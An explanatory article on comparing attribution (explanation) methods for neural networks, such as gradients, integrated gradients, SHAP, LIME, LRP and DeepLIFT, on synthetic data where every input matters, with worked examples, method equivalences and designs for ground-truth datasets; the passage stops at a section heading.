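# Comparing explanation methods on data with no irrelevant inputs

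## What a comparison on clean data can show

A neural network turns inputs, such as the entries on a loan application, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. It does this using a great many learned numbers, and reading them does not tell a loan officer why one applicant came out as high risk. An attribution method, often called an explanation method, gives each input a score for its part in one such prediction. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, and two of them often give different scores for the same prediction.

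When two explanation methods disagree on ordinary data, the disagreement is hard to interpret. Suppose one method marks the dog in a photograph and another marks the grass behind it. The second method may be wrong, or the network may have used the grass. One way to make the comparison easier is to build data in which every input bears on the correct answer. Any remaining disagreement then cannot come from background, noise or distracting features.

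### What an attribution method takes in and returns

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard description of an attribution method. The method takes a trained network, one input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and one output, usually the score for the correct class. It returns N numbers, one for each part of the input. A number is positive if its part of the input raised the output and negative if it lowered the output. For images, people usually display the numbers as a heatmap.

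Many methods also need a reference value, such as all zeros or the average, to measure a contribution against. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) explains that this is because asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified an alternative value for that input.

Saliency methods score how sensitive the output is to each input, usually from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. Relevance methods divide the output, or a change in it, among the inputs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity scores indicate "what makes this image more/less a car?", while relevance scores indicate what makes it a car at all.

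Saliency and relevance scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct. Ancona and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The saliency scores are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher, which correctly shows where the next dollar should go. With zero as the reference value, the relevance scores are $105,000 and $10,000. They rank the first investment higher because it contributes most of the predicted $115,000.

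*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that a map with one score per input cannot in general both reflect the network's local sensitivity and contain enough information to recover the output from the scores and the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) accordingly recommends comparing local and global scores separately.

The terminology makes it hard to tell whether a paper is measuring gradients or contributions. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes the two, using "sensitivity" for gradients and "saliency" for contributions. Two papers that both include a "saliency map" may therefore be showing different quantities.

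### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

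They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would perform better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer. But the highlights would not show how the model reached that answer. So neither user approval nor better user performance is evidence of faithfulness.

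*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews an experiment in which researchers replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones and found that many explanation methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network. They looked convincing either way because people find edges meaningful. According to the published evidence compiled in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), plain gradients pass this test, but guided backpropagation, a method that alters the gradient on its way back through the network, fails it.

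Faithfulness remains hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can watch a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies and can reach different conclusions depending on the task and the model.

### Disagreement on ordinary data

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, 21 said they had often run into disagreement, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. The interviewees counted explanations as disagreeing if they had different top inputs, a different order among them, opposite signs, or a reversal between two inputs the interviewees cared about,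 such as salary and credit score. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures.

The comparison covered six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input), Gradient times Input, and Integrated Gradients (the average gradient along a path from the reference value to the input, multiplied by the difference between the two). One dataset held records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each, from COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring the risk of reoffending. The rest of the data were records of 1,000 German loan applicants (twenty inputs each), 127,600 news sentences, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

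The methods disagreed on every kind of data, but to different degrees. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so the two methods tended to rank the seven inputs in opposite orders for those defendants. On news text, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words at the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on which unit of the image the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

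The pattern of agreement in the tabular results deserves more attention than the averages. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but all four pairings across those two groups disagreed. The first group measures saliency and the second measures relevance, so much of this disagreement may not be due to a mistake. This difference does not explain all the disagreement between methods, because on single pixels, other pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed about as badly as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did.

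The same researchers asked 25 people, about half of them from the earlier interviews, what they would do when explanations conflict. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had picked cases with high disagreement, so that figure does not estimate how common conflicts are. Participants said "it depends" in 38% of cases when asked which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient times Input 7.0% of the time.

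Most of the reasons they gave for their choices had no bearing on what the network computed. Of all the reasons, 33% concerned the theory behind a method or how recently its paper had come out. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Participants also described their daily work. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or do not know how to resolve a disagreement, comes from the 14 people who said they encounter such disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal favourites and rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring something like fidelity to the model. Fourteen people are too few to support a percentage, but their answers are consistent with the choices participants made on screen.

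### Where a disagreement can come from

Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree and left the causes to later work. On ordinary data, the disagreement has at least four possible causes, and they overlap.

A method may give scores to inputs that have no bearing on the answer. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) deliberately added control inputs known to be irrelevant. Many methods gave these inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied strongly from case to case. If two methods make this error on different inputs, their scores will disagree on inputs that don't affect the answer.

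The network may use inputs that nobody expected. This alone does not make two methods differ, since both explain the same network, but if they do differ, we cannot tell which one is mistaken. Ancona and colleagues point out that errors of the model are difficult to tell apart from errors of the method. High accuracy does not help, because knowing what a model predicts is not enough to know which inputs it relies on. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a study of 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana (2026) found that models with identical predictions can receive substantially different attributions, especially when one model is, for example, a set of decision trees and the other is linear.

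The methods may measure different things, and the split between saliency and relevance is the broadest case. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as a difference that comes from how methods remove an input or how they count interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more inputs together. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) also counts the choice of settings within a single method as a source of disagreement. For example, Ancona and colleagues had already shown that covering parts of a photograph with grey squares highlights the main subject only when the squares are large.

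Finally, several methods estimate their scores from random samples or a limited number of steps, and using too few of either introduces computational error. Krishna and colleagues raised the sample size until the scores settled, so this error probably explains little of what they found.

Clean data removes the first of these causes, because a method cannot assign a score to an irrelevant input if there are none. The other three need their own checks: tests of which inputs the trained network responds to, repeat runs with more samples, and a written statement of the quantity each method computes. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar sequence for ordinary data. Researchers would confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units, compare reference values and ways of removing inputs, and measure the approximation error. They would report a real disagreement only if all of these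 checks pass.

### What disagreement and agreement prove

If two methods are meant to compute the same quantity for the same network and input, and their results differ by more than approximation error, at least one is wrong, and possibly both. To determine which, the researcher needs ground truth, meaning inputs or effect sizes known in advance because someone built the data or the network that way.

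If the methods compute different quantities, both may be right, as with the two investments. Their disagreement can still be informative about the model, provided the reader knows what the quantities are. In a worked example from Sarpong and Commey, the function 1 − e^(−5x) has a gradient of about 0.03 at x = 1, while the change in output from x = 0 is about 0.99. Both numbers are correct, and the gap between them shows that the input had a large effect that has levelled off by x = 1. The example suggests that Sarpong and Commey go too far in concluding that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their reference value and other such choices, and that it otherwise reflects those choices.

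Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts only where the methods could have disagreed. Some methods are mathematically equivalent. Ancona and colleagues prove that one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, equals Gradient times Input whenever the network uses only rectified linear units, a very common component. Agreement between these two on such a network therefore adds no evidence. Methods can also share a bias. For example, two methods that both trace edges will agree on any photograph.

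One proven error is also not enough to reject a method. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs, which makes counterexamples easy to find and not very useful. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. On clean data, that means counting a method's errors and recording the kinds of cases in which they occur.

### What "clean" means

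A clean dataset is one in which every input affects the correct answer in at least some cases. Suppose there are two switches, A and B, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least one is on. The dataset of all four combinations is clean because each switch decides the answer when the other is off. But when A is on and B is off, flipping B doesn't change the answer, so it isn't a mistake for a method to give B a score of zero for that prediction.

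When switches A and B are both on and either is enough for a "yes", flipping one alone doesn't change the answer, even though the answer depends on them. Schwenke and Atzmueller, who work with logical data containing every possible combination of inputs, therefore keep two lists for each case. One holds the smallest sets of inputs that suffice for the answer, here A alone or B alone. The other holds every input that carries relevant information, here both. A method may match one list and miss the other, so "every input matters" cannot mean that every input should score highly in every case.

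*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024), which introduced the design, uses data that combine blocks of AND, OR and XOR gates with a block of irrelevant control inputs, so the data are not clean. Removing the control block would make them clean, because every remaining input decides the answer in at least one case.

The definition also concerns the correct answer rather than the network. A network can reach high accuracy on clean data while ignoring an input that rarely matters, and a faithful method would then give that input a score of zero. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by labels that record what a model should do, since a method must also explain a model's mistakes. Their warning applies to ground truth taken from the data until someone has checked that the network uses the inputs that determine the correct answer.

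## Choosing the methods and writing down what each computes

The name of an attribution method does not always identify a single formula, and some formulas have more than one name. Anyone comparing methods on clean data should therefore write out each formula, with its settings, before looking at any scores.

Sarpong and Commey list five choices to write down:

- The value function defines the model's output when some inputs are absent.
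- The reference is their name for the reference value.
- The path is the route from the reference to the input, for methods that add up gradients along a route.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input go through the model.
- The conservation rule fixes what quantity a method passes back through the network and how each layer divides it.

Most methods involve only one or two of these. The choice of output also matters. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the large input contributes 0.5 to the final output. If both are 100, each contributes only 0.25. In both cases, an input of 100 contributes 100 to the sum before the sigmoid.

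The rest of this section applies the methods to one small function, f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, at the point (1, 2, 3), where f = 8. All three inputs affect f. Raising x₁ by one always adds 2, while x₂ and x₃ interact, affecting f only through their product.

### Gradient, gradient times input and occlusion

The gradient score of input i is ∂f/∂xᵢ. Here the gradient is (2, x₃, x₂), which equals (2, 3, 2) at our point. A small increase in x₂ therefore raises the output by about three times that amount. These scores depend on the inputs' units. Recording x₃ in tenths changes its value from 3 to 30 and reduces its score from 2 to 0.2, although the prediction stays the same.

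Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, removes the dependence on units and gives (1·2, 2·3, 3·2) = (2, 6, 6). Each score estimates how much the output would fall if that input went to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way. Zero therefore acts as a reference value, although the user never picks one. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that standardising an input subtracts its average, so zero then means the average and the preprocessing has set the reference.

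Occlusion measures the fall in output directly. It replaces one input with a reference value, runs the model again and takes the difference:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

With zero as the replacement, the three new outputs are f(0, 2, 3) = 6, f(1, 0, 3) = 2 and f(1, 2, 0) = 2. Subtracting each from 8 gives (2, 6, 6).

These scores add up to 14, although the output is 8. Setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero makes the whole product zero, so the product's value of 6 is counted twice. Each score is correct for the removal it describes, but the three scores are not shares of the output.

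Occlusion and gradient times input give the same result here because the gradient for each input does not depend on that input's own value. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion to zero equals the input multiplied by the average gradient as that input alone moves from zero to its actual value. In our function, that average equals the gradient at the point. The two methods differ for the function x². At x = 3, gradient times input gives 18 and occlusion gives 9.

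### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients uses a straight line as its path from the reference x′ to the input x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The line from zero runs through the points (α, 2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient along it is (2, 3α, 2α), which averages to (2, 1.5, 1). Multiplying this average by the distances (1, 2, 3) gives (2, 3, 3).

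These scores add up to 8, which is the output minus the output at the reference value. This property is called completeness. It holds because the rate at which f changes along the line is the sum of each input's gradient times its rate of movement, and adding up those rates from one end to the other gives the total change in f. The same argument works for any path between the two points, as Sarpong and Commey note, but how the total is divided among the inputs depends on the path. For example, raising x₂ to its full value before x₃ gives scores of (2, 0, 6), while raising x₃ first gives (2, 6, 0).

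When the reference is (1, 1, 1), f starts at 3. The points on the line are (1, 1 + α, 1 + 2α), and the gradient there is (2, 1 + 2α, 1 + α), which averages (2, 2, 1.5) over the line. The inputs change by (0, 1, 2), so the scores are (0, 2, 3), which add up to 8 − 3 = 5.

The score of x₁ is now zero, although the function depends on x₁ everywhere, because x₁ has the same value at the input as at the reference and so accounts for none of the difference between 8 and 3. The method is correct here, and it is a mistake to expect every input in a clean dataset to score above zero.

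Scores can also satisfy completeness and still be wrong. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule for linear models that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Suppose one input contributes 5 and another −3, for an output of 2. The rule assigns them 1.25 and 0.75. These add up to 2, as completeness requires, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

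In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey. With a zero reference and a single step evaluated at the input, the formula becomes gradient times input. Ten steps, each evaluated at its far end, give (2, 3.3, 3.3) on our function. These values add up to 8.6 instead of the required 8, so completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic.

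### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a prediction, we start at the reference and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. An input's score is the average change in output at the moment it switches. As a formula over the set N of d inputs:

sᵢ = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S ⊆ N that leave out i

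Here v(S) is the value function, the output when only the inputs in S are present.

When all inputs start at zero, switching x₁ adds 2 in any order. Switching x₂ adds nothing if x₃ is still zero and 6 if x₃ has already switched. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x₂ scores 3, as does x₃. The result is (2, 3, 3).

When the starting point is (1, 1, 1), x₁ does not change, so it scores 0. Switching x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 when x₃ is 1 and 3 when x₃ is 3, for an average of 2. Switching x₃ from 1 to 3 adds 2 when x₂ is 1 and 4 when x₂ is 2, for an average of 3. The scores are (0, 2, 3).

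Both results match integrated gradients only because this function contains nothing more complicated than a product of two inputs. For x₂ · x₃² at x₂ = x₃ = 1, with zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₂ and 2/3 to x₃, because the squared input has the steeper gradient along the line. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither input adds anything without the other.

SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for models. The user has to choose the value function, and Sarpong and Commey describe three common ones:

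- The single-reference version fills in absent inputs from one reference point, as above.
- The interventional version averages over many reference points, usually drawn from the data. If (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are equally likely, our function gets the average of the two earlier results, (1, 2.5, 3).
- The conditional version averages over the data that match the inputs already present.

Researchers disagree about the last two. Critics of the conditional version object that it can give a nonzero score to an input the model ignores, because that input is correlated with one the model uses. Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The two versions agree when the inputs are statistically independent. Inputs are independent in a clean dataset that contains every combination equally often, so the dispute does not arise there.

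Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of its d inputs. Our function has eight such subsets, but the computation is generally impractical above about twenty inputs. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of the subsets.

### LIME

LIME makes its altered copies by removing parts of the input. It then chooses the simple model g, usually linear, to minimise

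Σ π(z) · (f(copy z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z records which inputs a copy keeps, the kernel π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated models. The scores are the coefficients of g.

LIME's scores can depend heavily on the kernel. With all eight copies of our input, zeros for removed inputs, and no penalty, equal weights give (2, 3, 3), the same as the Shapley values. If each removed input halves a copy's weight, the scores are (2, 4, 4). As the weight concentrates on copies with at most one input missing, the scores approach (2, 6, 6), the same as occlusion. LIME's agreement with either method therefore means little unless we know the kernel. KernelSHAP performs the same kind of regression with a particular kernel, no penalty, and an exact fit at the full input and the reference. When it includes every copy, its coefficients are exactly the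 Shapley values.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for how much of the output each unit receives on the way back to the inputs. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i (its output), wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and bⱼ the bias, a constant that unit j adds to its total. The most common version, LRP-ε, computes the relevance Rᵢ as

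Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the layer above. The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero.

Other versions treat positive and negative contributions differently. The α1β0 rule passes back only the positive ones, and the γ rule amplifies positive weights. Bach and colleagues deliberately defined LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so naming LRP without giving the rule for each layer doesn't fully specify the method. The problem is worse for transformers, the networks behind language models, which use attention weights to set how much each part of the input draws on the others. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), some versions of LRP hold the attention weights fixed, while another also propagates relevance through the calculation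 that produces them.

DeepLIFT works backwards too, but it compares every unit with its own state at the reference. Where backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, uses the slope of a unit's activation function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses

(aⱼ − a′ⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)

where the primes mark values at the reference. It multiplies these ratios and the weights along each route through the network, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

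Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for cases where an input has an effect even though its gradient is zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its gradient is zero when it is off, meaning its total input is negative. In their example, moving two inputs away from the reference turns off such a unit and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients for both inputs are then zero, but DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between them, as about −0.13 and −0.27.

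Our function is a formula, not a layered network, so LRP gives no scores until someone adds a rule for products or trains a network to compute the function. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues give a rule that splits an interaction equally between the two inputs. This rule gives (2, 3, 3) from zero and (0, 2, 3) from (1, 1, 1), the same as integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues follow DeepLIFT's public code and use the ordinary gradient for operations with several inputs. For our product, this gives (2, 6, 6) from zero, which adds up to 14 and violates completeness. They report the same failure for products in general, and they find that DeepLIFT differs from integrated gradients on recurrent networks, which multiply signals internally.

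### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which process images through layers of grids known as feature maps. For each map Aᵏ in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The heatmap is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM marks regions that raise the class score, at the coarse resolution of the convolutional layer it uses. It does not divide the output among pixels, and its ReLU discards evidence against the class. Sarpong and Commey add that averaging the gradients can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. A variant named HiResCAM avoids this problem by omitting the averaging. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to a table of three numbers, so it belongs in a comparison only if the clean dataset consists of images.

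| Method | What the score measures | What the user sets | Scores from (0, 0, 0) | Scores from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change at the input | Signed or absolute values | (2, 3, 2), no reference | (2, 3, 2), no reference |
| Gradient times input | Estimated loss if one input goes to zero | Scaling of the inputs | (2, 6, 6) | Not available |
| Occlusion | Actual loss if one input changes | Replacement value, number of inputs removed at once | (2, 6, 6) | (0, 3, 4) |
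| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from the reference | Reference, number of steps | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Shapley values, SHAP | Average change over all orders | Value function, reference, number of samples | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |
| LIME, equal weights | Slope of a fitted linear model | Kernel, removal, penalty, number of samples | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |
| DeepLIFT, product rule | Share of the change from the reference | Reference, rules | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |
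| LRP | Share of the output | Rule for each layer, ε | Needs a network | Not available |
| Grad-CAM | Regions that raise a class score | Layer, class | Needs an image network | Not available |

### When two methods share a formula

LRP does not look like a gradient method, but a change of variable turns it into one. Ignore ε and divide each unit's relevance by its activation, writing mᵢ = Rᵢ/aᵢ. The LRP rule becomes

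mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · mⱼ

Backpropagation uses the same rule, except that it has the slope of the activation function where LRP has the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So m is the gradient, and the relevance of an input, xᵢ · mᵢ, is gradient times input.

The proofs by Shrikumar and colleagues and by Ancona and colleagues rest on the following conditions:

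- Every activation function is a ReLU.
- The biases may take any value, but zⱼ in the denominator must include them.
- The stabiliser ε is small enough to ignore.
- Every layer uses this same rule.
- LRP starts from the same output score that the gradient differentiates. Starting from another number multiplies all the scores by a constant, which is why *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the two methods as equivalent "within a scaling factor".

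It is easy to overlook whether LRP's denominator includes the bias, but this changes the scores. For example, a single ReLU with two inputs, both equal to 1, weights of 3 and 1, and a bias of −2 outputs 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. With the bias in the denominator, LRP gives 2 · 3/2 = 3 and 2 · 1/2 = 1, the same as gradient times input. Without it, the denominator is 4 and the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Leaving out the bias makes the scores add up to the output, but it also attributes the bias's effect to the inputs. If two inputs contributed 0.01 each and the bias 10, each input would score 5.01. The simple LRP rule in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) includes the bias, but other software may not.

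DeepLIFT needs stricter conditions to equal gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-ε equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and every activation function outputs zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and tanh do. DeepLIFT with a zero reference therefore equals gradient times input in a ReLU network with no biases. The single ReLU above shows why the biases matter. At the zero reference its total is −2 and it outputs 0, so DeepLIFT's ratio is (2 − 0)/(2 − (−2)) = 0.5 and the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, whereas gradient times input gives 3 and 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT because the unit is off for the first half of the path.

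Published summaries do not always state these conditions correctly. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP-ε reduces to gradient times input only on networks without biases, a stricter condition than the proofs require. Trained networks usually have biases, so a researcher who followed this would often count LRP-ε and gradient times input as two methods when they compute the same formula.

The biases also explain why LRP's scores may not add up to the output, even though completeness is the usual argument for LRP. On a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of gradient times input over all inputs, plus a combined bias term. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirmed this identity numerically, with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose a ReLU network learned our function and matched it at (1, 2, 3), with output 8 and gradient (2, 3, 2). LRP-ε would give scores of (2, 6, 6), which total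 14, so the relevance would add up to the output only if the biases received the remaining −6.

### Choosing a set whose agreement means something

Two methods that reduce to the same formula on the network under study should count as one. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), for example, gives the same formula for gradient times input and LRP-ε on ReLU networks.

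An experiment by Higgs and colleagues indicates how much this matters. They trained a ReLU network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, from its three current values, all of which affect the forecast. They scored 500 points with seven attribution methods. They also applied the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients directly to the Lorenz equations.

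The ten sets of scores fell into three groups. The gradient was in one group, gradient times input and three versions of LRP were in another, and integrated gradients and exact Shapley values were in the third. Each set computed from the equations fell into the same group as the network methods that shared its formula, which is good evidence that the formulas produced the grouping. Four of the seven network methods were in the gradient-times-input group, so a majority vote would have favoured that group simply because it had the most members.

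However, versions of the same method were not always interchangeable. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the ε and γ versions of LRP but only 0.68 with the α1β0 version, even though only one layer used the α1β0 rule. The correlation with the ε version was below 1, probably because ε was 0.1, which is too large to ignore.

Methods with different formulas must give the same scores on some models. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and occlusion all agree on a linear model, provided that zero is the reference. They also found that the methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly. The methods disagreed on a recurrent network with the same accuracy of 87.3%. Agreement on the shallow network indicates that the model is nearly linear, but it cannot show that any of the methods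 would handle an interaction. Our function likewise cannot distinguish integrated gradients from Shapley values, because the two must agree on a product of two inputs. Comparing them requires data with more complicated interactions.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) group methods by what they target: sensitivity, contribution relative to a built-in reference, contribution relative to a chosen reference, and contribution relative to the average prediction. Taking one method from each group avoids most duplicates, but the methods in every pair then measure different quantities, so no disagreement can expose an error. A better set includes at least two methods that calculate the same target in different ways.

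For a ReLU network with a handful of inputs, a reasonable set is the gradient, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, with the last three using the same reference. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the most directly comparable because both divide the same change in output, but they evaluate the network at different points. If the inputs are on/off switches, Shapley values use only combinations that occur in the data, while integrated gradients also uses points where a switch is partly on, which do not occur in the training data. Agreement between the two methods would suggest that the network behaves sensibly between the training points. The researcher can also include LIME if its kernel is fixed in advance. DeepLIFT adds less because Ancona and colleagues found that it closely tracks integrated gradients on networks without multiplications.

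A single line can describe each method, such as "Integrated gradients of the score for 'yes' before the final sigmoid, straight line from (0, 0, 0), 200 steps, signed." From that line, a reader can recompute the scores and tell whether another method in the set was measuring the same thing.

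## Building data in which every input matters

Checking an explanation method's scores requires data with a known right answer, even when a formula defines what the method should compute. Researchers build such data by adding up separate effects, by listing every case of a logical function, or by placing a signal at a known position in an image or time series. This ground truth ranges from a signed number for each input to an outline of where the signal lies.

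### Sums of separate effects

The simplest clean dataset gives each input its own effect and adds the effects up:

y = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Moving input i from its reference value x′ᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever the other inputs are. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values must all return this number if they use the same reference, because there are no interactions for them to divide differently among the inputs. The correct gradient score is the slope of gᵢ at xᵢ. The formula therefore gives the exact size and sign of every saliency and relevance score.

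Koenen and Wright built most of their simulations this way, with twelve inputs that all affected the output, plus random noise. In one design the twelve effects were equally strong. In another, four inputs had a coefficient of 0.1, four had 0.4 and four had 1, which shows whether a method still picks up weak effects. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a package of small tests that each isolate one behaviour. It sets the network's weights by hand so that the network computes a weighted sum exactly. With zero as the reference, the correct score of input i is its weight times its value.

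The weights alone are not the right answer for a single case, because an input at its reference value contributes nothing. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, criticise earlier benchmarks for tables of data on this ground: many supply one importance per input for the whole dataset, while attribution methods explain individual cases. Their own task has three inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct answer is "yes" if

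0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Each input can determine whether the sum exceeds the threshold, so the dataset has no irrelevant inputs. To get the ground truth for one case, the researchers lower one input by one step and record how much the network's output changes.

That choice largely determines which methods can do well. At x₁ = 1 the first term contributes its full 0.5, but the sine curve is flat there, and lowering x₁ by 0.01 changes the sum by only about 0.00006. The ground truth therefore measures sensitivity to small changes. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64. The lower score is better read as a sign that integrated gradients, with its reference of zero, was computing something else. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead count such results among the limitations of current methods.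 A ground truth based on returning each input to zero would probably have ranked integrated gradients above the plain gradient.

Adding a product term to a sum of separate effects makes it possible to test how a method handles interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, among other formulas. The size of the interaction is then known exactly, but each method still divides it between x₃ and x₄ by its own rule. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates data in which the strength of the interaction and the correlation between inputs are set separately. Changing one at a time shows which of them makes two methods give different explanations.

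### Complete truth tables

A logical function of on/off inputs has a limited number of cases, so a dataset can contain all of them. Three inputs give 8 cases and twelve give 4,096. Switching any inputs on or off produces another case in the dataset, so the correct occlusion scores and Shapley values can be calculated from the dataset alone.

However, the table doesn't determine a correct gradient, because it doesn't specify what happens between off and on. It also can't show curved effects, because a straight line perfectly fits the effect of an input with only two values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* points out that mostly binary data therefore cannot separate methods that describe each input's effect as a curve. The study excluded every dataset with more than 60% binary columns.

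*Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020) tested eight explanation methods on truth tables, which the researchers' group published as benchmarks. According to the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each dataset has twelve on/off inputs and 4,096 cases, one for each combination. Only the first columns determine the label. In the XOR dataset, the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is on, and the other ten inputs never affect it. An extra column lists the relevant inputs for each case.

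### Which inputs are relevant in one case

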